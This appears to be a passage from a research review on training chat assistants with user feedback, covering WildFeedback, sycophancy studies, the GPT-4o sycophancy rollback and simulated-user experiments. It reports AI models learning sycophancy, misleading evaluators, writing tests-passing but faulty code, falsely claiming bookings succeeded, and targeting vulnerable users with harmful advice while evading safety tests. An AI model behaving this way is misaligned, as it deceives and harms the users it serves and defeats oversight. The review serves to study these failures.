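*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to check conversations for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who used ChatGPT models for free in return for sharing their logs. About 12.8% of the 148,715 conversations with more than one turn contained at least one sign.

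When a user complained about a reply, that reply became the rejected answer. GPT-4 then summarised what she seemed to want and, with an added instruction to be safe, wrote the preferred answer to match. This procedure produced 20,281 pairs. The user never saw the preferred answer, so each pair combines her real complaint with GPT-4's prediction of what would have satisfied her.

Models trained on these pairs did better than models trained on comparisons made entirely by GPT-4. In one test, a Llama model trained on WildFeedback beat its rival in 45.5% of cases and lost in 38.8%. When the AI judge also had a summary of what the user wanted, the model's win rate rose to 50.8%. The researchers chose test cases with typical preferences, so these figures don't show how well the model would serve users with unusual ones.

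Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used the same source of chats but counted feedback more broadly:

| Type of user message | Share |
|---|---|
| New request | 40.40% |
| First message of a conversation | 27.07% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were further attempts with feedback. This category includes messages such as "Could you provide more details?", which may come from a user who was disappointed with the answer or from one who liked it and wants more. A system that treats every such message as a complaint will sometimes learn to avoid good answers.

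In this method, the model rewrites its earlier reply using the user's follow-up, and the rewrite is treated as preferred to the original. Each training example also includes a summary of the user's past conversations, so the model can learn individual preferences, such as for statistics or analogies. The method then discards rewrites that an existing reward model scores below the original, and a further filter removes low-quality examples.

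Much of the benefit credited to users' feedback depends on filtering with a reward model. Training improved the model's results on two groups of tests by 23.4 and 17.7 percentage points with the filtering, but by only about three points without it.

A comparison within the study shows more clearly what the follow-ups added. The untrained model beat ChatGPT's original replies 32.5% of the time, according to an AI judge imitating the user. Training on rewrites made without the user's follow-up raised this to 46.3%, and using the follow-up raised it to 52.0%. On these figures, about 14 of the 19.5 points gained came from rewriting alone and about 6 from what the user had said. Ten people who judged a sample of replies also preferred the trained model to the untrained one, but they weren't the original users either.

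### Two studies that disagree about follow-ups

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, concluded that users' follow-up messages are useful for understanding users but too noisy to be a reliable training signal. Praise was rare and could be misleading. Messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and reading them showed that this was because some users thank a model for agreeing to do something it should have refused.

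The researchers focused on follow-up messages in which users complained about a reply. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite those replies both with and without access to the follow-up. In one of their two sets of chats, a reward model that was also given the follow-up preferred the rewrite that used it only 48% of the time. When the reward model was given only the original request, the figure fell to 19%.

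They then trained small models on the rewrites. When the complaints came from WildChat, access to the follow-up raised one model's score on a test of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10, but lowered its score on a harder test with longer and more detailed requests from 28.0 to 23.4. The second model showed the same pattern, with a much larger fall on the harder test.

Liu and colleagues suggest that training on follow-ups teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which is unhelpful when the request already spells everything out. In the case of the wedding speech, "Make it funnier" is excellent guidance for the next draft, but if the model learns to put jokes into every wedding speech, it will annoy users who want a sentimental one.

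Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback works and that the AI judges are at fault. They first excluded complaints that reflect personal taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan, which left about 48% that should apply to anyone asking the same question. They then had a large model and a small one revise 1,000 real replies, with and without the user's feedback, and checked whether each revision fixed the problem.

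| Result on real conversations | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Problems fixed without feedback | 70% | 26% |
| Problems fixed with feedback | 89% | 53% |
| Judge preferred the real fix when only the version with feedback had one | 34% | 54% |

In the cases in the last row, one answer had fixed the problem and the other hadn't, yet a strong AI judge often missed the difference or called a tie. The judge did worst on problems that the large model couldn't solve by itself, perhaps because a model that can't find a fault also can't tell when someone has fixed it. In a version of the experiment where the researchers planted the faults, the judge also tended to favour changes of style over corrections of substance.

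The real-data figures need some caution. Another AI judge decided whether a problem was fixed by checking the revision against the user's feedback, and only one of the two revisions was written with access to that feedback, which gave it an advantage. The judge also agreed only weakly with a human annotator on real conversations (kappa 0.24). Agreement was much higher on the planted faults (kappa 0.81), where feedback still raised the share fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the large model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the small one.

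So feedback clearly helps to repair the answer that prompted it. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues did no training, and improving a second answer for one user doesn't show that training on the feedback would improve first answers for everyone. Their findings weaken the evidence that Liu and colleagues took from a reward model's scores, and also raise doubts about the training tests, which were graded by GPT-4. Shi and colleagues had similarly found that GPT-4 often failed to favour the answers that fitted users' wishes until it was given those wishes. An A/B test of a model trained only on the complaints that apply to everyone would settle the question much more fairly than another AI evaluation.

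### When users give thanks for failed work

Even a perfectly understood reaction can't reflect facts the user didn't know. Suppose the assistant tells the woman it has booked a caterer, and she thanks it warmly. If the booking never went through, the training example is wrong even though her thanks are sincere.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this problem with small models that worked by day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased a simulated user. In a customer-service test, the customers could see the conversation but not the database that recorded whether the task was done. The system interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures that a customer had thanked it for.

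Politeness caused problems even when users knew the outcome. In a shopping test, one version of the system counted remarks like "thanks for trying" as approval, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed close to the best achievable level for two weeks but then declined, partly because clear verdicts were scarce. The models were tiny and the users were simulated, so the exact figures won't carry over to a commercial assistant, but the remedy probably will. Where the system can check the outcome itself, as with a booking, that check should decide whether the attempt succeeded.

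### Users missing from the data

Most users never react, and those who do aren't typical. Shi and colleagues warn that dissatisfied people were about twice as likely to comment, which may give a minority too much influence. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a wedding speech and 900 of them like the result. If 2% of the happy users say so and 20% of the unhappy ones complain, the log will contain 18 thanks and 20 complaints, so more than half the feedback will be negative even though 90% of the users are content.

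The data can also be biased in the opposite direction, toward people who keep using the assistant. Someone who gives up after one bad answer leaves no follow-up message to learn from, while someone who stays for ten turns leaves nine. Jin and colleagues kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback, which any method that learns individual tastes has to do, so people who tried the assistant once and left had no influence on the result.

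Different signals also come from different users, or from users in different moods. Training on heart reactions made Meta's assistant more bubbly. But when Jin and colleagues had an AI model summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users, it classified 84.5% as wanting a serious, professional tone and only 4.9% as wanting a casual, friendly one. The products and their users differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a developer who collects only hearts will get data mostly from people having a friendly chat.

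A developer can find out what silent users think by asking a random sample of all users a short question, including those who have never reacted. In the wedding example, 200 replies from such a sample would contain about 20 complaints, which is the right proportion. Some people will ignore the question, so the developer should report how many answered and whether they use the assistant similarly to those who didn't.

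Other users are missing because they or their employers have declined to share their data. Under terms that Anthropic announced in August 2025, consumers can switch off training on their chats, while conversations under its business terms are excluded from training by default. OpenAI has had a similar arrangement. People who opt out may well be those with the most sensitive questions, such as those about their health or marriage, and excluding business accounts removes a good deal of professional work. Collecting more data from the remaining users won't fill that gap. A developer can ask some of the missing users to consent to a separate study, or pay annotators who do similar work, but it shouldn't assume that the remaining users represent them.

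## What models learn when trained to win approval

Training turns feedback into a score and makes a model produce more of whatever raised that score. Better answers usually raise the score, but flattery and wrong answers that sound right can too. Both users and annotators can be swayed in these ways, for different reasons.

### How approval rises without better answers

Suppose a man plans to leave his job and open a café. He shows an assistant his forecast, which leaves out the rent, and asks what it thinks. The assistant could point out the missing rent, or it could praise the plan and add some encouraging figures. If praise gets more approval, training makes praise more likely, even though nobody at the company wanted that and the model need not intend to deceive him.

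The effect is strongest where the model can't win more approval by giving more correct answers. For example, an assistant might answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, and judges might approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, or 600 answers in all. If it lacks the knowledge to correct the other 500, it can still win more approval by making them more convincing. If judges then approve 65% of the wrong answers, total approval rises to 725, although the assistant still answers only half the questions correctly.

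Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between an answer's correctness, people's approval of it, and the score a reward model gives it. Training directly raises only the score. People's approval tends to rise with it, because the reward model reproduces people's judgments, including their mistakes. Correctness improves only to the extent that the score depends on it.

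The man with the café wants his plan to be good, so praise pleases him, and he can tap thumbs-up months before his first rent bill arrives. An annotator has no savings at risk and may well prefer the reply that mentions rent, but only if he reads the forecast closely enough to notice that it leaves out rent.

The model also has more information about a user than about a typical annotator. As Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a model generally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user's messages may reveal that he is lonely, proud or easily led. Annotators who judge their own conversations with the model, as Anthropic's did, may reveal such traits too.

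### Early evidence from annotators

The best-known early study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often gave up correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

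To find out whether annotators had encouraged models to agree with users, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's published data and had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful. Agreement with the user's views was one of the features that best predicted which answer annotators chose. But no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and annotators also tended to favour more truthful answers.

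Researchers tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored an answer that supported the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. That figure overstates the problem, because the researchers compared the most persuasive of 4,096 false answers with a correction that gave no explanation. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

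The annotators, who had no internet access, also usually preferred the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The misconceptions weren't their own, so they can't have preferred the false answers because they felt flattered. Annotators can therefore teach a model to agree with users just because they can't tell when users are wrong.

Some of Claude 2's sycophancy was present before its reinforcement learning began, so preference data isn't the only source. Choosing answers with the reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy, while the full training increased others.

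Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model to win approval makes people worse at spotting its mistakes. In one task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students could run a program and had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.

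| Task | What the reward was based on | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions about a passage | Earlier evaluators' verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

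Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

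The results on passage questions have a serious weakness. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the passages were cut so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, by GPT-4o's estimate. The reward model's input did not include the passage. The reward model therefore could not reward answers for being correct, so the language model could learn little except persuasion.

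Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering. Training on the Chatbot Arena reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only this set-up, out of the original three, and didn't repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues told them the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators also lack information, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

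The evaluators did accept more wrong answers after training, but given the criticism, the experiment shows only what can happen when neither the model nor its reward has access to the truth. That may be the case for a specialised question that no annotator can check. The experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

### How much users and annotators reward agreement

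More recently, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta compared three sets of preference data in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, so they had an AI model judge both whether the user's claim was sound and how far each answer agreed with it. The model's yes-or-no verdicts on whether an answer showed unwarranted agreement matched people's about 92% of the time.

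The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user than the alternative did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

| User's claim | Chatbot Arena visitors | Anthropic's annotators | Community Alignment annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Wrong moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |
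| High-stakes claims | +16.3 | +2.9 | +1.8 |

Much of the preference for agreement in Anthropic's and Chatbot Arena's data is harmless, because it appears where the user is right. The exception is that Chatbot Arena's visitors also prefer agreement with wrong moral claims, such as a man's insistence that he was entitled to read his girlfriend's messages. People who bring their own quarrels to an assistant may like it to take their side, while annotators have less reason to care.

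That explanation is only a guess, since the three datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions. Some categories may contain only a little over 100 comparisons. One of the researchers, Smitha Milli, also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset that has the best result. The team didn't train a model on any of the data, so the differences between the datasets don't show how much sycophancy each would produce.

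People judging answers to their own prompts can't fully explain these gaps, though Lambert raises this concern and it also appears in the newsletter Interconnects. Chatbot Arena's visitors and Anthropic's annotators both judged their own conversations, yet they differed by 20 points on wrong moral claims.

Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write judging rubrics for 20 pleasant-sounding values they thought likely to encourage sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Small models trained on these rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rubrics that favoured the opposite values. The difference was small but appeared for all 20 values, and it grew during training.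 Randomly chosen values had no consistent effect.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described the best-documented failure in a commercial assistant in two posts. It released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

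The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data, so the size of that effect is unknown.

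Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. An A/B test also suggested that the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update despite their unease because the evaluation and A/B test results were favourable.

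The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because it partly measured what the model had been trained to improve. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people used ChatGPT. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more, and a test that uses the same kind of ratings will count that as an improvement.

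By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something had gone wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its second, it promised to test for sycophancy before releases, let volunteers try some models early, and give testers' impressions more weight. It also said it would block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good.

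Later in 2025, OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on ways to measure ChatGPT's long-term usefulness, as well as whether people like an answer in the moment. Outsiders can't tell from this how much weight thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings now carry.

GPT-4o apparently learned from other user signals besides thumbs. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that it learned from users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on user signals improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. The Journal adds that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, referred to such signals in a memo. This seems to be the December 2025 memo in which he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges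 ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). If so, OpenAI still saw user signals as a way to improve its product.

### Training on thumbs from simulated users

GPT-4o flattered users in general. Williams and colleagues studied whether training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could teach a model to treat some users worse than others. They had a small, safety-trained Llama 3 model talk to simulated users, trained it on those users' ratings, and repeated the process. The simulated users were language models with instructions on how to react.

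| Setting | What earned positive feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking help | Not hearing about a booking error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

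The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the advice setting, the model raised its score by changing what the user did between messages, which goes beyond telling users what they want to hear.

The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible and only a few exploitable. Each user had a short background, which described the exploitable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when exploitable users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else proper advice. It also learned to target them when their backgrounds didn't describe them as gullible.

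Simple arithmetic shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users are sensible and 20 are exploitable. Good advice gets a thumbs-up from 70% of the sensible users and 20% of the exploitable ones, while harmful encouragement gets one from 10% of the sensible users and 90% of the exploitable ones.

| What the model does | Thumbs-up from sensible users | Thumbs-up from exploitable users | Total |
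|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone well | 686 | 4 | 690 |
| Encourages everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encourages only the exploitable users | 686 | 18 | 704 |

The model gets the most approval by singling out the 20 exploitable users. An A/B test would show a gain of about 2%, but no one could tell from the total how the model had achieved it.

These experiments show that models can learn such a strategy when training rewards it, but not that any commercial assistant has learned one. The researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable and concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. Real users also don't come with a paragraph that describes their weaknesses. The models were small, though larger ones, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

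Commercial models respond to information about the user, though they may not have learned to do so from feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 of them, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on questions from invented users. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Adding someone else's profile instead made little difference. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% of those who seemed open to it.

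### Remedies that helped and remedies that backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the model remained almost as harmful in therapy-style chats. But it scored better on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

They also had GPT-4o mini remove conversations with harmful replies before each round of training, which often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter detected lies more easily than gentle discouragement. In therapy-style chats, it removed most of the plainly harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful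 behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the trained models. When only 2% of users were exploitable, their scores were no different from the original model's. Asking the model to reason before answering almost never prevented the harm, and in its reasoning it nearly always justified the bad advice as good for the user.

Sharma and colleagues had some success with a simpler remedy. They added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored, and the answers it then selected were less sycophantic. The reward model could already respond to such a request, so part of the problem was how the developer had prompted it.

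### Warning signs for developers

A developer should be suspicious if approval rises while accuracy on independently checked questions stays flat. This doesn't prove there is a problem, since clearer writing can also make people happier with the same facts. Measuring approval separately for right and wrong answers helps to show which is happening. In the example of the 1,000 questions, judges approved 80% of right answers both before and after training, so the whole increase came from wrong answers.

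Another sign is that the model's answer to the same facts changes with the user. To test for this, the developer can submit the café forecast once as the user's own, once as a rival's, and once with a profile that describes an anxious man who hates criticism. The tone may reasonably differ, but all three replies should mention the rent.

Developers should also check which users account for a rise in approval. If most of it comes from a few users, developers should read those users' conversations. They must use real conversations from the population that supplied the feedback, because general test questions may lack the cues that trigger the behaviour.

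Where an assistant carries out tasks, the developer should check its claims of success against the system's records and also count how many people who asked for a booking ended up with one. The records check alone would have missed the model that talked people out of booking.

Experienced testers may dislike a model that scores well. When this happened at OpenAI, the testers had only a vague feeling to weigh against the scores. A developer could ask testers for the conversations that bothered them, have someone describe what the replies have in common, and count how often the old and new versions reply that way.

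## Testing both sources against what people want on reflection

Someone who gives an answer a thumbs-up today may regret following it next month, and the rating doesn't reveal whether they will. To test how well clicks, ratings or annotators' verdicts match what people want on reflection, a developer needs separate evidence of those considered wishes. There are five main ways to get it, and none is a perfect standard.

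### Five ways to look for a considered preference

Suppose a man has quarrelled with his brother over who should look after their mother, and asks an assistant whether he should apologise. The developer could ask him a month later whether the advice was good, when he knows how his brother reacted. But he may have forgotten what the assistant wrote, and if he followed the advice, he has a reason to defend it. His answer is also a stated preference, and if he fills in the survey while waiting for a bus, he may think no harder about it than he did before tapping thumbs-up.

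A survey can ask a user what sort of advice he would ideally want, as opposed to what he would enjoy hearing, without waiting for his later judgement. The question brings out his wishes about his own habits, but it also encourages answers that sound respectable, since few people will say that they would ideally hear only praise.

People can also restrict themselves in advance, for example by setting a daily app limit that they can't easily lift. A limit is better evidence than a survey answer because the person has to give something up. But it is still a decision made at one moment, and guilt may have prompted it. It also covers only the amount of use, so it doesn't show which posts or answers the person would rather have missed.

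Researchers can temporarily take the product away from some people and compare them with people who keep it. Such experiments have found that social media use can lower well-being. Participants learn what life is like without the product, which is hard to imagine while using it every day. However, leaving a network while all your friends stay on it may feel worse than if everybody left. The experiment also measures the effect of the whole product rather than of any particular recommendation.

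The last method is to measure the outcome, such as whether the brothers are on speaking terms or whether a viewer got to bed on time. This doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the advice. But someone has to decide which outcome counts as good, and a man whose brother has treated him badly may be right to break off contact. Outcomes also have many causes besides the answer a person received, so the developer needs a lot of people and should assign answers at random.

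Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when the methods have different weaknesses. If a daily limit and a survey a month later agreed, that would be quite convincing. Agreement between two questions on the same page is less convincing, because people can give the respectable answer to both.

### What Twitter's users said about their feed

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what its users said they wanted. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

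Overall, participants rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated its political tweets lower than the newest political tweets, by 0.18. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a political tweet picked by the algorithm would be rated lower than one of the newest political tweets about 55 times in 100. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the algorithm would have succeeded in an A/B test on time spent.

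Readers also judged the political tweets picked by the algorithm to be much angrier than the newest political tweets (by 0.75 standard deviations). The algorithm's picks as a whole expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents than the newest tweets did.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. Its tweets expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than those chosen by Twitter's ranking. But nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common as before. People evidently chose politics they agreed with when asked directly, so a developer can't assume that replacing clicks with survey answers will broaden what people read.

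The answers weren't especially reflective either. Participants were paid to judge about twenty tweets in a row, each straight after reading it. They were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users overall. The third feed could draw only on those twenty or so tweets, about half of which the algorithm had chosen. The study is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ over politics, but it doesn't show which people would stand by a month later.

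### Recommending what people would ideally read

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment, which tested recommendations based on what people would ideally want. First, 898 people rated news articles twice, once for how much they actually wanted to read each one and once for how much they would ideally want to. The researchers used these ratings to train models that predict both preferences for a new person. In the main study, 6,488 people reacted to 42 posts and then received one recommendation, which was based on their predicted actual preference, based on their predicted ideal preference, or picked at random.

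The two models often made different recommendations. The ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the recommendations differed. All ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
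| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who got the ideal recommendation also said they would pay about 19% more for the service, though nobody had to pay.

The main weakness is that everybody had to read the recommended article, even those who had declined it. On a real site, people get no benefit from an article they don't open. We can roughly correct for this if we assume that only those who chose the article had read it, and treat a rating of 1, the bottom of the scale, as no benefit. The average gain in feeling better off is then 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 points for the ideal recommendation and 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14 for the actual one, which is nearly a tie. For time well spent, the actual recommendation leads by 1.49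 to 1.30. These figures shouldn't be taken literally, because people who decline an article presumably do something else instead.

The measures may also favour the ideal recommendation. Someone who thinks finance tips are the respectable thing to want may also think it respectable to say the tips left him better off. The researchers didn't check whether anybody later used them.

Recommendations based on actual preferences still beat random ones on every measure, including whether people felt better off. People's preference for what is tempting is therefore some guide to what they value, though a prediction of their ideal preferences is a better guide.

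### Limits that people set for themselves

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) used binding decisions instead of ratings. The experiment took place in 2020 and covered six major platforms (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). Some participants got a phone function that let them set a daily limit for each app, which they usually couldn't override straight away. The experiment had 1,933 participants and was divided into three-week periods, and some participants were also paid $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use during one of those periods (The Hamilton Project, 2026). The payment tested whether a temporary cut in social media use changes later use, which would be a sign of habit.

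People who could set optional limits on their social media use spent substantially less time on it. Someone with perfect self-control would gain nothing from such a limit, because she could stop when she meant to. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or about 37 minutes a day for someone who spends two hours a day on these apps.

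The 31% estimate depends on the model's assumption that people really want what they plan in advance. Infante and colleagues would ask what justifies that assumption. Allcott and colleagues also found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, so someone who needs a limit may not set one. The limits participants chose could therefore understate how much of their use they would reject on reflection.

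If the estimate is roughly right, it also counts in favour of behaviour logs, since more than two-thirds of use has some other cause. But a developer can't tell from the log which 37 minutes the person would rather not have spent.

### Flattering advice about real quarrels

A chat assistant's users can approve of advice that makes them behave worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it over eight exchanges with one of two versions of GPT-4o, assigned at random. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and unacceptable.

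On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right. They were about half a point less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. They also rated the quality of its answers about half a point higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

Cheng and colleagues ran two further experiments with 1,605 people, who imagined themselves in disputes where a Reddit community had judged the person to be in the wrong. The results were similar, and telling participants that the reply came from a human instead of an AI didn't change its effect on their judgement. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the dispute. Of the letters by people who had read a disapproving reply, 75% contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% of those by people who had read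 an approving one. Writing a letter is closer to acting than giving a rating is, although participants didn't send the letters.

Participants often described the flattering version as objective or fair. Stanford (2026) suggests this was because the models seldom said outright that users were right and instead used neutral, academic-sounding language. When someone asked whether he was wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model called his actions "unconventional" and credited him with wanting to understand the relationship.

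The experiment had no neutral version because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. It therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Nobody established who was at fault in the real quarrels either, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined disputes avoid this problem because the community had already judged who was at fault.

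In the ratings, approval and willingness to take responsibility moved in opposite directions. The researchers collected the ratings immediately after the chat, so the ratings don't show what participants thought of the advice later. If the man in the quarrel wanted an outside view of his own conduct, his high rating would wrongly suggest that he got one.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a longer study that included the neutral version Cheng and colleagues lacked. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or had no assistant. Most people prefer to take such matters to friends and family rather than to an AI, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker in the flattered group than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. The effect is small, but it appeared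 early and lasted all three weeks. It was linked mainly to feeling understood by the assistant, not to becoming more certain. Evidently, waiting a few weeks before asking users for their opinion won't correct for flattery if the assistant is still flattering them.

### Ratings and regret in conversations with Claude

Anthropic has users' ratings of real conversations, including some in which users had already acted on the advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could disempower users by leading them to false beliefs, making their moral judgements for them, or taking over decisions that ought to reflect their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

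Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower got a larger share of thumbs-up than average in all three categories. When the harm appeared to have happened, ratings depended on whether the user had noticed it. Users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average, and most expressed no regret. Users who had acted against their own values gave ratings well below average. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back to write "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

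The low ratings partly result from the method, because an AI classifier often recognised these cases by the user's regret. They can't show how often people regret following an assistant's advice, since the data miss anyone who regrets it and never comes back. The study also has no record of how the same users would have rated a different answer. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings might reflect a lasting wish to defer to the assistant, in which case they wouldn't conflict with users' reflective preferences. Even so, the contrast between the two groups suggests that a later rating helps only if the user has found out what went wrong.

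Measured outcomes give little reason to trust the ratings on personal advice. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to people's psychological health or well-being. In one, people readily followed the assistant's advice. These results don't show that the conversations did harm, but they suggest that willingness to follow advice is a poor measure of how much it helps.

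### Whether annotators come closer

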